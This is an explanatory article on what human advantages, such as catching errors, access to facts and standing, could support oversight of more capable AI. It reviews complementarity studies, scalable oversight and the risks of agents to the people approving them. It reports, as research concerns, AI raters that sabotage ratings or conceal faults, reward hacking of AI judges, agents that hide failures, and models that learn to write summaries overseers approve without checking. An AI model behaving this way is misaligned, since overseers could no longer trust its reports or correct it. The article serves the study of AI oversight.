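# Human Advantages That Could Support Oversight of More Capable AI

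## What comparative advantage means and what oversight needs

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means setting an AI system's goals, checking its work, and being able to correct or stop it. The old case for giving these jobs to people was that they understood the work better than the machine did. That case weakens as AI systems overtake people at more tasks, and researchers have looked for other things that people might still contribute. People may catch some errors that AI misses. They may know things about a place or an organisation that nobody has told the AI, or be physically present where it is not. The values an AI should serve are human values, and people may accept certain decisions only from someone they can hold to account. Which of these advantages an oversight scheme could depend on, and for how long, is an open question.

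The question also applies to current AI. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models are rapidly getting better at the work involved in AI research and development, and that their abilities are getting harder to measure. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. As of August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that it does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. AI is improving more slowly at work that can't be graded automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated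 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR's rating of the newest models on evaluation design rose from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

### The jobs within oversight

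Oversight involves several jobs with different requirements. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a hospital tool that reads head scans for bleeding. Someone has to specify what the tool should do, for instance how many false alarms the hospital will accept to avoid missing a bleed. Someone may have to supply facts that the scan does not contain, such as a fall that morning. Someone has to find errors, either in a single report or in how the tool's results drift over time, as the clinical safety officers in the example do. Someone authorises the treatment, and someone must be able to stop the tool and send the scans back to human readers.

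Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to their own tendency to go along with that output, override the system and stop it. It does not list choosing the system's goals or supplying it with facts. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that the article requires a person who is able to override the system, not just one who is present. The duties for one large group of high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them to December 2027.

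Of the five jobs, authorising is the first to suffer from the volume of decisions. AI agents, which carry out long chains of actions on their own, take far more actions than anyone can approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual terms for such arrangements: a person *in* the loop approves each decision, a person *on* the loop watches and steps in on exceptions, and a person *over* the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. But according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), approval becomes largely a formality unless the reviewer has usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and some means of changing the outcome.

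So AI progress does not affect the five jobs equally. Finding errors in expert work requires skills close to those needed to do the work, and people can quickly lose the ability to find them as AI improves. Stopping a system requires much less skill. A hospital manager who cannot read a scan can still withdraw the AI tool that reads it, if the manager has control over the tool and a reason to act.

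### Absolute and comparative advantage

A hopeful argument from economics is that people will keep a role in checking even if AI becomes better at it. An essay at Econlib, an economics site, illustrates the idea with a master weaver and an apprentice. The master is better at everything, including winding yarn onto bobbins, but the apprentice winds the bobbins because the master would give up more cloth by spending an hour away from the loom. The master has an *absolute advantage* in both tasks, which means doing a task better or faster than someone else. The apprentice has a *comparative advantage* in winding, which means giving up less of other work to do it. The economist David Ricardo formalised the distinction in 1817.

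Suppose an AI can check 100 reports or write 50 plans in an hour, while a person can check 2 reports or write half a plan. The AI is 50 times faster at checking and 100 times faster at planning. But in the time each takes to check one report, the AI could write half a plan (50 ÷ 100), while the person could write only a quarter of one (0.5 ÷ 2). The person therefore has the comparative advantage in checking.

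The gain shows up if the two of them have one hour and 20 reports to check:

| What the person does | What the AI does | Reports checked | Plans written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 checks, 40 plans | 20 | 40 |
| Writes half a plan | 20 checks, 40 plans | 20 | 40.5 |
| Checks 2 reports | 18 checks, 41 plans | 20 | 41 |

Output is highest when the person checks. The argument sounds reassuring because the person would keep the comparative advantage in checking even if the AI became a thousand times faster at both tasks, since the ratio between the AI's two speeds would stay the same.

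Even in economic terms, comparative advantage does not guarantee that hiring the person is worthwhile. The person's hour yields one extra plan, which may be worth less than a wage. Each report also takes 30 minutes instead of 36 seconds, and the loss from the delay may exceed the value of the extra plan. The gain also depends on the AI's time being scarce. If its operator can start another copy for less than the price of the person's hour, hiring the person saves nothing. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* discusses a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that Ricardo's law did not keep horses out of the glue factory once cars arrived.

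### Why the result does not carry over to oversight

The whole gain in the table comes from not leaving a worker idle. The table counts the person's two checks as equal to any two of the AI's, which is reasonable if a check is just a unit of output. But in oversight, checks are meant to find problems, and two checks that take the same time can differ completely in what they find.

Suppose 100 reports in a pile are faulty and an AI's check finds 90 of them. One person checks the same pile and finds 60, all of which the AI also found. This person adds nothing to the total, and replacing some of the AI's checks with theirs would make the result worse. A second person finds only 30 faulty reports, but 5 of those are among the 10 that the AI missed, which raises the total to 95. The second person is the more useful checker despite finding fewer faults, and comparing speed or opportunity cost would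 not have identified them.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, put the same point formally. They define the value of a source of information, *v*, as the most it could reduce the expected loss from a decision if someone used it perfectly. What an AI (*A*) adds to a human decision-maker (*H*) is then

*v*(*A* | *H*) = *v*(*A*, *H*) − *v*(*H*).

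Oversight requires reversing the formula, so that a person's contribution is *v*(*A*, *H*) − *v*(*A*), the value of both together minus the value of the AI alone. This contribution is zero for the checker who found the same 60 faults, but it can also be larger than anything the person could achieve alone. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease is very rare and treatment requires a high level of confidence. The AI has historical records and test results, and the clinician has bedside observations, but neither set of information gives enough confidence to treat without the other.

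Using such a difference to make better decisions also requires knowing when to believe the person. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) defines the *opportunity* as the share of cases in which the person is right and the AI wrong, and the *risk* as the share in which the person is wrong and the AI right. Even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers beats the better of the two only by the smaller of these shares, so there is nothing to gain if either is zero. A combination of human and AI judgement shows *complementarity* when it is more accurate than the better of the two alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that nobody can measure complementarity directly while the decisions are being made, so an overseer can see it only afterwards.

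A different AI could also serve as the second checker, and could do it faster than a person. Shi and colleagues have some evidence in favour of using a person, based on how far errors coincide. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors, they found 0.41 for people paired with a model and 0.60 for two models, Sonnet and Gemini. The second figure comes from only one pair of general-purpose models, and a model trained specifically to make different errors might close the gap.

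An AI's check can also fail because the AI notices a fault and doesn't report it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) give as one reason to keep people involved that AI systems that rate other AI systems might learn to sabotage the ratings. People can sabotage things too, but institutions have long practice at guarding against it. A concealed fault counts as a missed one, so an honest checker of modest ability could help a good deal here if they can find the fault at all.

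### Skill, access and standing

How long a human contribution to oversight lasts depends on its source. An *advantage in skill* lasts only until AI can do the task equally well. A programmer has this kind of advantage when they spot a flaw that the AI missed in the same code. A new model can suddenly end the advantage even if the oversight scheme stays the same, and the overseers may not find out until they repeat their tests.

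A person has an *advantage in access* when they have information the AI lacks or are somewhere it is not, like a nurse who saw the patient this morning. However capable the model becomes, this advantage lasts until someone connects the database, installs the camera, sends in a robot or writes down the rule that everyone in the office knows. Amin and colleagues offer theoretical support for treating access separately by showing that, when an AI draws on a fixed pool of sources, the share of its information that a human expert already has stays roughly constant as the AI improves.

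Amin and colleagues also warn that people tend to treat an AI's advice as independent evidence even when it rests on facts they have already considered, so they count those facts twice. In their model, if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using its advice, the AI ends up deciding alone, even where it and the person have little information in common. But Amin and colleagues compare only the person alone, the AI alone, and the person with the AI's advice. They leave out the arrangement in which the nurse reports what she saw and someone or something else combines it with the other evidence. Access to information the AI lacks may be a better reason to ask people for facts than to give them the final decision.

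Skill and access to information are easy to confuse in practice. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) offers a way to measure whether human decisions carry information that the AI's decisions do not use. A positive result could mean that the AI never received the information, or that it did but failed to use it. One way to test this is to give the AI the information and repeat the comparison, since the human advantage should disappear if it came from access.

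An *advantage in standing* comes from being the person whose values, rights or responsibility are at stake. A patient who consents to surgery has this advantage, and she keeps it however good surgical AI becomes. She could lose it if the entitlement to decide changes, because she delegates the choice, a legislature transfers it, or people stop caring who makes it. Jain and colleagues describe human preferences as a set of cases in which people are "definitionally more accurate" than any AI. That covers whether the patient would trade a year of life for less pain, but not whether the operation will give her that trade.

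Finding errors relies mostly on skill, and supplying facts relies on access. Saying what is wanted relies on standing, as does authorising, at least when the person who signs is accountable for the result. Stopping a system does not fit neatly into any of these categories, because it depends mainly on the person keeping control of a switch that the AI cannot disable.

### Scalable oversight

The main technical response to the loss of skill is *scalable oversight*, which uses AI to help people supervise AI whose work they could not judge unaided. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Jain and colleagues prefer the name *amplified oversight*, because "scalable" can also mean just getting through more items. In one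 method, debate, AI systems argue for competing answers and a person judges between them. In another, an AI critic points out flaws for the person to weigh. Bowman and colleagues tested the general idea by giving non-experts hard questions and an unreliable chat assistant that knew more than they did. Participants using the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, though the results come from only four participants on each of two tasks, with a 2022 model. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones and found that success depends heavily on the setting. At one fixed gap in ability, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and less than 14% of the time in three other games, and the rates fell further as the stronger system improved. As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no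 documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

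## Four views on relying on human advantages

Debate, AI critics and other kinds of scalable oversight all involve a person, and researchers disagree about what that person contributes. Some hope to exploit the fact that people and AI make different mistakes. Others think people's skill matters less than their right to decide, because AI is supposed to serve human wants and some decisions call for a human judge. More pessimistic researchers think every human advantage is temporary. Still others think people could oversee AI much better than they do now, but that current products make this harder.

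### People and AI make different mistakes

Jain and colleagues, a team from Google DeepMind, argue for building oversight around complementarity. Their case has four premises:

1. People and AI get different cases wrong, even where the AI is more accurate overall.
2. Something measurable, such as the AI's confidence, shows in advance which cases a person is more likely to get right.
3. AI can help people with those cases without talking them out of correct answers.
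4. Leaving oversight to AI alone carries risks that its average accuracy does not reveal.

An AI's confidence can help decide which cases to give a person. Suppose an AI assesses 100 reports. It is confident about 80 and gets 76 of those right. It is unsure about the other 20 and gets only 10 right, for a total of 86. A person gets 70% right, on easy and hard reports alike. If the person takes only the 20 reports the AI is unsure about, they get 14 right, and the total rises from 86 to 90.

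*Hybridisation* means collecting human and AI answers separately and choosing between them case by case. *Routing* is the rule that decides which cases go to a person and whose answer counts. The example depends on the AI's confidence being informative. If the AI were equally sure of all 100 reports, nobody could tell which 20 should go to the person.

The other technique that Jain and colleagues propose is *rater assistance*, in which an AI helps the person who is grading another AI's output. The danger is *over-reliance*, where the person accepts an AI's answer that their own judgement or the evidence should have led them to reject. They think this depends on the form of the help, and that an assistant that shows the sources it found but not its verdict leaves the judgement to the person. Combining the two techniques beat the AI alone on their fact-checking task. Shi and colleagues, who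 had much less success on tasks closer to AI safety, still call complementarity a feasible engineering target.

Leaving oversight to AI has risks even if AI judges well. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, accept that AI overseers are often more effective than people and easier to use at scale. But an AI overseer may share blind spots with the system it is watching and so miss the same faults. Deceptive inputs may also fool it. It is also exposed to *reward hacking*, in which an AI earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Training a model to satisfy an AI judge rewards the model for finding the judge's errors.

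Jain and colleagues suggest that a mixed team would be harder to exploit, because a trick aimed at the AI's weaknesses may not work on the person. They also point out that current AI is uneven, so a model that outperforms people across a field may still do unexpectedly badly on particular problems in it. Xu and colleagues add that in some fields an AI's confidence does not match its accuracy. This mismatch is a reason to keep people involved, but it is also a problem for hybridisation, because routing usually relies on the same confidence scores.

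If AI raters become better than people at everything, Jain and colleagues expect people to move from rating to supervising the AI raters. People would still provide examples for training the raters and judgements for testing them. Under methods such as constitutional AI, which trains a model on a written set of principles, people would still write the principles. AI could help with each of these jobs, so people would again have to decide how to combine human and AI work.

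They call complementarity a "moving target", partly because the raters in their study improved with practice until they no longer benefited from help that had once been useful. They want a repeatable way to find out where people still add something, rather than a fixed division of labour. They expect this to become harder to find out, because researchers need trustworthy answers to judge both people and AI against, and experts may no longer be able to supply them.

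They also have a political reason for trying. They expect that, by default, AI alone will consistently do better than people working with AI, which would leave organisations little reason to keep people in most decisions. A law requiring a human overseer can't make that overseer useful. They think research on complementarity is one of the few technical ways to address this problem.

### People have standing, whatever AI can do

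The economics writer Noah Smith does not think that people will stay ahead in skill. The title of his February 2026 essay *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026) concedes as much, and he adds that humanity's future is now mostly out of its own hands. In May 2026 he nevertheless argued that people would keep an edge in one thing, which is knowing what they want. His argument has these steps:

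1. AI has made essays, code and reports cheap to produce, so checking them has become the scarce part of the work.
2. Whether a piece of work is good depends partly on what the person who asked for it wanted.
3. As AI improves at everything that has an objective standard, the checker has less and less of that to check. What remains is whether the work serves its purpose.
4. Checking therefore turns into alignment, which means making an AI's goals match human goals.

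When a company asks an AI for a sales forecast, a reviewer has to check the sums if the AI still makes arithmetic mistakes. Once the AI stops making such mistakes, the reviewer can skip the sums but still has to judge whether the forecast answers the question the company cares about. Smith compares this reviewer to the tedious boss in the film *Office Space*, who makes engineers fill in pointless forms. The boss knows less than the engineers, but he keeps them working on what the company wants.

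Smith doubts that AI could take over the checking, because the AI that checks has flaws of its own. He cites an experiment in which language models that screened job applications preferred CVs they had written themselves. The researchers found ways to cut this bias by about half, but people first had to decide that they did not want it. A second AI that checked the first might have its own slightly different goals. Smith can imagine an AI that knows people better than they know themselves, but he expects that it would also have its own aims, so people would still need to keep it on task. He accepts that people can be wrong about what will make them happy, as when they buy houses far from city centres and end up less happy.

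Smith calls this edge a comparative advantage, but he is mostly describing standing. Part of his argument does depend on the limits of present AI, which could change. He says today's systems cannot reliably predict whether people will find their output useful.

The economist Daniel Susskind approaches standing differently, by asking what paid work would be left if AI could do every economically useful task more productively than people. Part of his answer is work that people believe a human *ought* to do, like sentencing an offender or deciding to fire a weapon. He calls these the *moral limits* to automation. They concern how someone reaches a decision, so a machine that reaches better decisions does not automatically remove them.

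Susskind identifies several grounds for such beliefs. Some people follow Immanuel Kant in holding that only rational beings have the capacity for moral judgement, which a machine could imitate but not possess. Others hold that only a person can be held responsible for what happens. Susskind takes another ground, solidarity, from the philosopher John Tasioulas, who sees value in a human judge sharing a rational nature with the person being judged.

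In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas (2024) considers whether AI should replace appeal judges. He starts from a passage in Plato about two kinds of doctor. Slave doctors rush from patient to patient, prescribing by trial and error and explaining nothing. Free doctors question the patient, explain the illness and give no treatment without consent. A patient might get the same medicine from either, but only the free doctor treats the patient as someone who can reason.

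Tasioulas thinks that people in court would lose something similar if a machine decided their case, and he divides the loss into three parts. The first is *explainability*. A judge should give reasons that legally justify the ruling and that actually led to it. He mentions Lex Machina, a system that apparently predicts the outcome of American patent cases better than patent lawyers do, using facts that cannot justify a ruling, such as the names of the judges and law firms. A justification that a machine composes afterwards is also inadequate if it played no part in the decision.

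He also values *answerability*. A judge commits to a ruling and answers for it to the person it affects. The designers of an AI judge could answer for the system in general, but Tasioulas considers this a different and more diffuse kind of responsibility, since they may not have foreseen the particular ruling. He uses *reciprocity* to mean that judge and citizen both use their reason to follow the same law, so a citizen can argue a case and hear a reasoned reply. He grants that real judges often fall short of all this, and that greater consistency or lower cost might justify an AI judge in some settings. He wants people to weigh each proposal separately.

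Susskind's other source is the philosopher Ruth Chang, whom he quotes on the idea that keeping a "human in the loop" could bring AI into line with human values. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang calls this the leading strategy in the field and proposes a new version that puts people in the loop at hard choices. A choice is hard, in her sense, when the options are *on a par*, meaning that they can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equally good. The choice between becoming a physician and becoming an architect may be an example. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she says that ethics, law and economics all go wrong by assuming that one value must be better than, worse than or equal to another.

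The distinction affects what a machine may do. Chang thinks that if a machine is merely uncertain which option is better, nothing about the options themselves rules out tossing a coin, but that in a hard choice a coin toss is never acceptable on the basis of the options themselves. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* explains her reason, which is that people can *commit* to an option and thereby make it better for them. For example, someone who commits to a partner makes that partner the best person to spend their life with. People shape their future values through such commitments, and Chang thinks that machines can never do this for them. If she is right, even a perfect record of what people want today would omit the values that they will form only by choosing.

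Chang does not want a person involved in every decision. She thinks a ban on machines that choose for people would be unenforceable and too late, since algorithms already select people's news and approve their mortgages. She proposes instead that machines be able to recognise hard choices. According to *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, she now leads a project on designing AI systems this way, with a British AI safety grant.

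These writers agree that standing matters more than skill, but they would give the overseer different jobs. Smith needs people to supply preferences. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, criticises basing AI ethics on satisfying as many preferences as possible, and wants people to take part in decisions and answer for them. A good opinion survey would do very little to meet his demand, though it might meet much of Smith's.

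### Every human advantage is temporary

Susskind also provides the best material for the pessimists, although he doesn't go as far as they do. He calls the process by which machines take over tasks that people used to do *task encroachment*, and describes it as gradual and unpredictable but relentless.

His main evidence is that experts have repeatedly predicted limits on what machines could do, and machines have then exceeded them. In an influential 2003 economics paper, David Autor and colleagues wrote that machines could do "routine" tasks, for which people can spell out the rules. "Non-routine" tasks seemed safe because they depend on *tacit* knowledge, which people use without being able to put it into words. Medical diagnosis looked like a clear example, because doctors could not write down the rules behind their judgement and so there was nothing to program. Other economists placed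 the limit at tasks that need social intelligence.

Susskind's explanation is that the experts assumed a machine would have to do the task as a person does. Diagnostic systems now match doctors without copying their judgement. Many look for patterns that a photograph of the problem shares with thousands of earlier ones. Tax preparation also seemed to need a personal touch, but software could do it without being as friendly as an accountant because most customers just wanted a completed tax return.

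Applied to oversight, the argument would go like this:

1. Past attempts to say which tasks machines could never do have failed.
2. They failed because machines do not have to work in the way people do, and that is still true.
3. Nobody has a better method for telling which of the remaining human advantages will last.
4. So nobody should design an oversight scheme that needs one of them to last.

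A safety reviewer who says that spotting a certain fault takes years of experience is in much the same position as the doctors. The reviewer may be right about how people learn to spot it, but an AI might find it another way. Smith is confident about human wants, but he is close to Susskind on this point. In *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, he writes that even the most plausible predictions about human work tend to fail almost as quickly as people make them.

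Economists have responded with models that arrange all tasks along a spectrum, with people on one side of a movable cut-off and machines on the other. The cut-off's position depends on cost as well as ability. Some robots fold laundry more productively than people, but a human cleaner is much cheaper. Likewise, a human overseer could keep the job for a while after AI became better at it simply because the AI was expensive, which would benefit the overseer but not make anyone safer.

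Susskind thinks that some work would remain for people even at the end of this process, because of three limits. He then finds a weakness in each of them:

| Limit | Why people would keep some tasks | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| General equilibrium | Leaving people idle is wasteful, so they do the tasks in which they have a comparative advantage | There may be too little demand for those tasks to pay a living wage |
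| Preference | People like some things better when a person does them | Tastes change, or much better results outweigh them |
| Moral | People believe that a person ought to do certain tasks | Results become so good that they outweigh the belief |

Economists use "general equilibrium" to mean the state in which prices and wages in all markets have adjusted to one another. In some of Susskind's own models, workers crowd into a shrinking set of tasks and their wages fall to zero. Other economists have more hopeful models, but these depend on the economy continuing to create new tasks that suit people. This limit offers little for oversight in any case, because a person can have a comparative advantage in checking without finding anything.

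The preference limit covers aesthetic tastes, such as a liking for hand-tailored suits, and an interest in human achievement, which is why people still watch human chess players long after computers overtook them. Susskind also includes empathy, by which he means feeling something as well as recognising an emotion. Machines already recognise emotions well, but he sees no progress towards machines that feel, and a dying patient may want the company of someone who does. He doubts, though, that people would still insist on a human doctor or judge if machines became far better. Tastes could even reverse. Smith says he has seen many people pay extra for a driverless taxi to avoid sitting with a driver.

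Susskind thinks that whether the moral limit survives depends on the reasoning behind it. Someone who wants human judges partly because they expect fairer verdicts from them would change their mind if machines performed well enough, but someone who wants human judges whatever the verdicts are like would not. Susskind finds it plausible that people would keep this second belief, though he expects that ever better results from machines would make it harder to hold. Tasioulas does not hold it, because he allows large enough benefits to outweigh the loss of a human judge.

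Susskind also suspects that arguments from explanation will weaken over time. A doctor pressed to explain a diagnosis eventually appeals to instinct and experience, and an AI may soon be able to give a better explanation. This does not fully answer Tasioulas, who wants the reasons a judge gives to be the ones that produced the ruling, because an AI could give clearer reasons than any doctor even if those reasons did not produce its decision.

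### Current systems waste the advantages people have

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, are less interested in how long human advantages will last than in what AI products do to them now. They write about AI agents, and their argument has four parts:

1. People need to oversee agents while the agents are working. Nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance, and reviewing the finished output misses some errors.
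2. Current agents do not give overseers what they need in order to judge.
3. Using agents for long periods weakens the attention and skill that oversight requires.
4. Developers and employers could do much to prevent this, but they put the agents' performance first.

A programmer who uses a coding agent has to do their own work while guarding against the agent's mistakes. The agent produces plans, tool calls and file changes faster than anyone can read them, and periodically asks for permission to continue. To answer properly, the programmer would have to remember the plan, understand the current step as an expert would and foresee its side effects. Most requests are harmless, so people eventually approve them without looking closely, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Companies tell users to double-check the results but give them almost no means of doing so. Much of what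 the user sees is the agent's own account of its work, and agents sometimes conceal failures. Mitchell and colleagues hold that a human in the loop is a real safeguard only if that person can see what the agent is doing without relying on its account.

Some approvals are meaningless regardless of the state of the person giving them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, points out that an agent that asks for approval after taking an irreversible step is only notifying people of it. It recommends measuring whether overseers detect problems, how well they intervene and whether the situation recovers, because having an approval button doesn't show any of these.

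The claim about weakening skills goes back to a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge on what she called the ironies of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails and someone has to take over. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer", and they draw on early studies of AI users to argue that the same is happening with agents.

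Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could feed on itself, though they do not claim to have observed the full loop. A tired overseer approves a plan because its summary reads smoothly. The developer counts the approval as a success and uses it to train the next model. That model learns to write summaries that are even easier to approve, and overseers look even less at the plans behind them. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the developer treats approval as a sign of good work. The loop is a problem for anyone who hopes that people will make oversight harder to game, because the AI learns to exploit the overseer.

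As a remedy, Mitchell and colleagues propose *cognitive scaffolding*, or support for the overseer's thinking. Developers could have people record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. Employers could have staff regularly do the underlying work without AI, and could make sure that nobody oversees an agent they would personally benefit from approving. Employers could also plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether overseers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues like measures such as planted errors, breaks and job rotation because these work even when the overseer's judgement has already slipped. They admit that users may dislike products that make them think harder, and that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance.

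Mitchell and colleagues expect three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Their answer is that a search engine leaves its user to assess a result, while an agent acts and its user has to authorise each step. They add that agents are changing faster than people can get used to them. The second objection is that better logs and explanations will solve the problem. They partly agree, but explanations help only if people read them critically, and no interface will fix an exhausting shift. The third is that well-aligned AI will not need oversight. They reply that nobody has shown that such AI is achievable, and that training AI on human approval works badly if the people approving have stopped paying attention.

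It is uncertain how much the scaffolding would achieve. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use agents, criticizes research on oversight for consisting mostly of general frameworks or controlled experiments with artificial checking tasks. Researchers therefore know little about what overseers do in their ordinary work, which makes it hard to tell which of the proposed measures would help. This is also a reason to be cautious about complementarity experiments with paid online raters.

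### Where the views are compatible and where they part

A single oversight scheme could draw on all of these views. In the hospital example, where an AI tool reads head scans, radiologists could examine the scans that the tool is unsure about, while patients decide which risks of treatment they will accept. The hospital could repeat its comparison of radiologists and AI whenever the supplier updates the tool, and drop the human check when it no longer finds errors. Until then, radiologists could read some scans unaided to keep in practice.

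The views also overlap. Jain and colleagues appeal to both human values and human skill, and their "moving target" resembles Susskind's encroachment. Mitchell and colleagues can accept that AI will overtake people at many tasks. Their proposals would still matter for standing, because a patient who signs whatever recommendation appears on the screen makes little use of the right to decide. But where AI finds every fault that people find, and more, better working conditions for human checkers would not improve the checking.

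The real disagreements come down to these questions:

- **Do people still catch errors that AI misses, and can anyone tell beforehand which cases to give them?** Jain and colleagues are betting on both. Susskind's history suggests that such cases will become rarer, but not how soon.
- **Do local knowledge and physical presence last longer than skill?** None of the four views rests mainly on access, although much practical oversight does.
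- **Does an AI have to ask people what they want?** Smith and Jain and colleagues think so. Critics reply that a capable enough AI could predict what a committee of people would tell it.
- **Is the demand for a human decision-maker a moral requirement or a taste?** Tasioulas sees a real value behind it. If it is only a taste, it could fade as people get used to machines.
- **Does overseeing AI wear people down whatever the design?** Mitchell and colleagues think that better products and working practices would prevent much of the damage. If they are wrong, relying on human skill would gradually use it up.
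- **Do human advantages disappear faster than institutions can respond?** Retesting people against each new model works only if the results arrive before the next model does.

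## Whether people still catch errors that AI misses

People still catch errors that AI misses. In the largest study of this on tasks related to AI safety, a group of three lay people was right and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on about one question in eight. Using this ability to improve oversight has proved much harder, because people who get help from an AI tend to repeat its mistakes, and nobody has found a reliable way to tell beforehand which cases need a person.

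### How much people could add

Shi and colleagues collected answers to 3,957 questions from people and from Sonnet. They took the most common answer among three people as the human one. Each question then falls into one of four groups:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| **Total** | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

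People could correct Sonnet on the 12.7% of questions that only they got right, but they could also wrongly overrule it on the 15.5% that only Sonnet got right. Someone who always knew which of the two answers to believe would be right on 78.0% of the questions, the 65.3% that Sonnet got right plus the 12.7% that only the people got right.

Simple arithmetic shows why the smaller of these two shares limits the gain. Let *b* be the share of questions that both get right, *o* the opportunity and *r* the risk. People score *b* + *o*, the AI scores *b* + *r*, and a perfect chooser scores *b* + *o* + *r*. Subtracting the better of the two single scores gives

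(*b* + *o* + *r*) − max(*b* + *o*, *b* + *r*) = min(*o*, *r*).

In this case the best possible gain is 12.7 percentage points.

A real routing rule does worse than a perfect chooser. It raises accuracy when people correct Sonnet's errors and lowers it when they replace right answers with wrong ones. Sending every question to people would gain 12.7 percentage points and lose 15.5, lowering accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to the people's 62.5%. To be useful, a rule has to send people more questions where they correct an error than questions where they introduce one.

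The opportunity also depends on how often people and Sonnet get the same questions wrong. If their errors were independent, people would have been right on 62.5% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, and the opportunity would have been 21.7%. It was only 12.7% because questions that are hard for Sonnet tend to be hard for people too.

### What three studies found

Research on earlier AI gave little reason to expect a person and an AI together to outperform the better of the two alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. According to the summary in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, the combinations did slightly worse than the better of the two on average, by 0.23 standard deviations. But people with AI help outperformed people without it by 0.64 standard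 deviations.

Jain and colleagues got a better result on fact-checking. They asked trained fact-checkers to establish which of 1,918 sentences were accurate. The sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to real users. The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that searched the web, picked out quotations and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the level of agreement among the usable runs as its confidence. The human raters were 475 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the human raters' majority verdict was right on 80.6%.

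The AI's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 of the sentences. The AI got 60.5% of these right, while people got 71.3%. Giving just these sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%. This helped because the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, and because people's accuracy fell much less than the AI's on the sentences the AI was unsure about.

Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of AI help on separate groups of people. On the 280 sentences, individual raters got 67.3% right without help and 73.3% when they saw the AI's search results and selected quotations but not its conclusions. No other kind of help produced a statistically significant improvement. This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts reached 86% when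 the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. In a larger follow-up, routing the 280 sentences to people who saw only the evidence brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

The evidence may explain only part of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. People from the earlier rounds could take part in the follow-up, so some raters had already practised. In a later round, unaided raters had improved so much that routing reached 90.3%. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which probably inflates the result slightly.

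Xu and colleagues tried to extend this success to more kinds of tasks. They gathered 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, fact-finding, long texts and detecting deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and about 420 people from Prolific supplied the human answers. The researchers dropped one source because GPT-5-mini got 98% of it right. They used 40% of the remaining questions to set their routing rules and tested the rules on the other 952.

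GPT-5-mini got 68.9% of the test questions right, people got 49.9%, and the best combination of the two got 69.3%, an improvement of about four questions over the AI alone. With such a large gap in accuracy, people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, while the reverse was true on 27.9%. Choosing perfectly between their answers would still have raised accuracy to 77.8%, but the routing rules left 93% to 99% of the questions with the AI.

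Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which people and AI were more evenly matched. Their 3,957 questions came from eight sources, including tests of whether an AI agent's plan is safe, whether a message is deceptive and which of two replies a user would prefer. They used two models, Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and 416 human raters. Some people worked unaided. Others saw three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. Another group worked on questions that Gemini had split into parts. Gemini filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to them.

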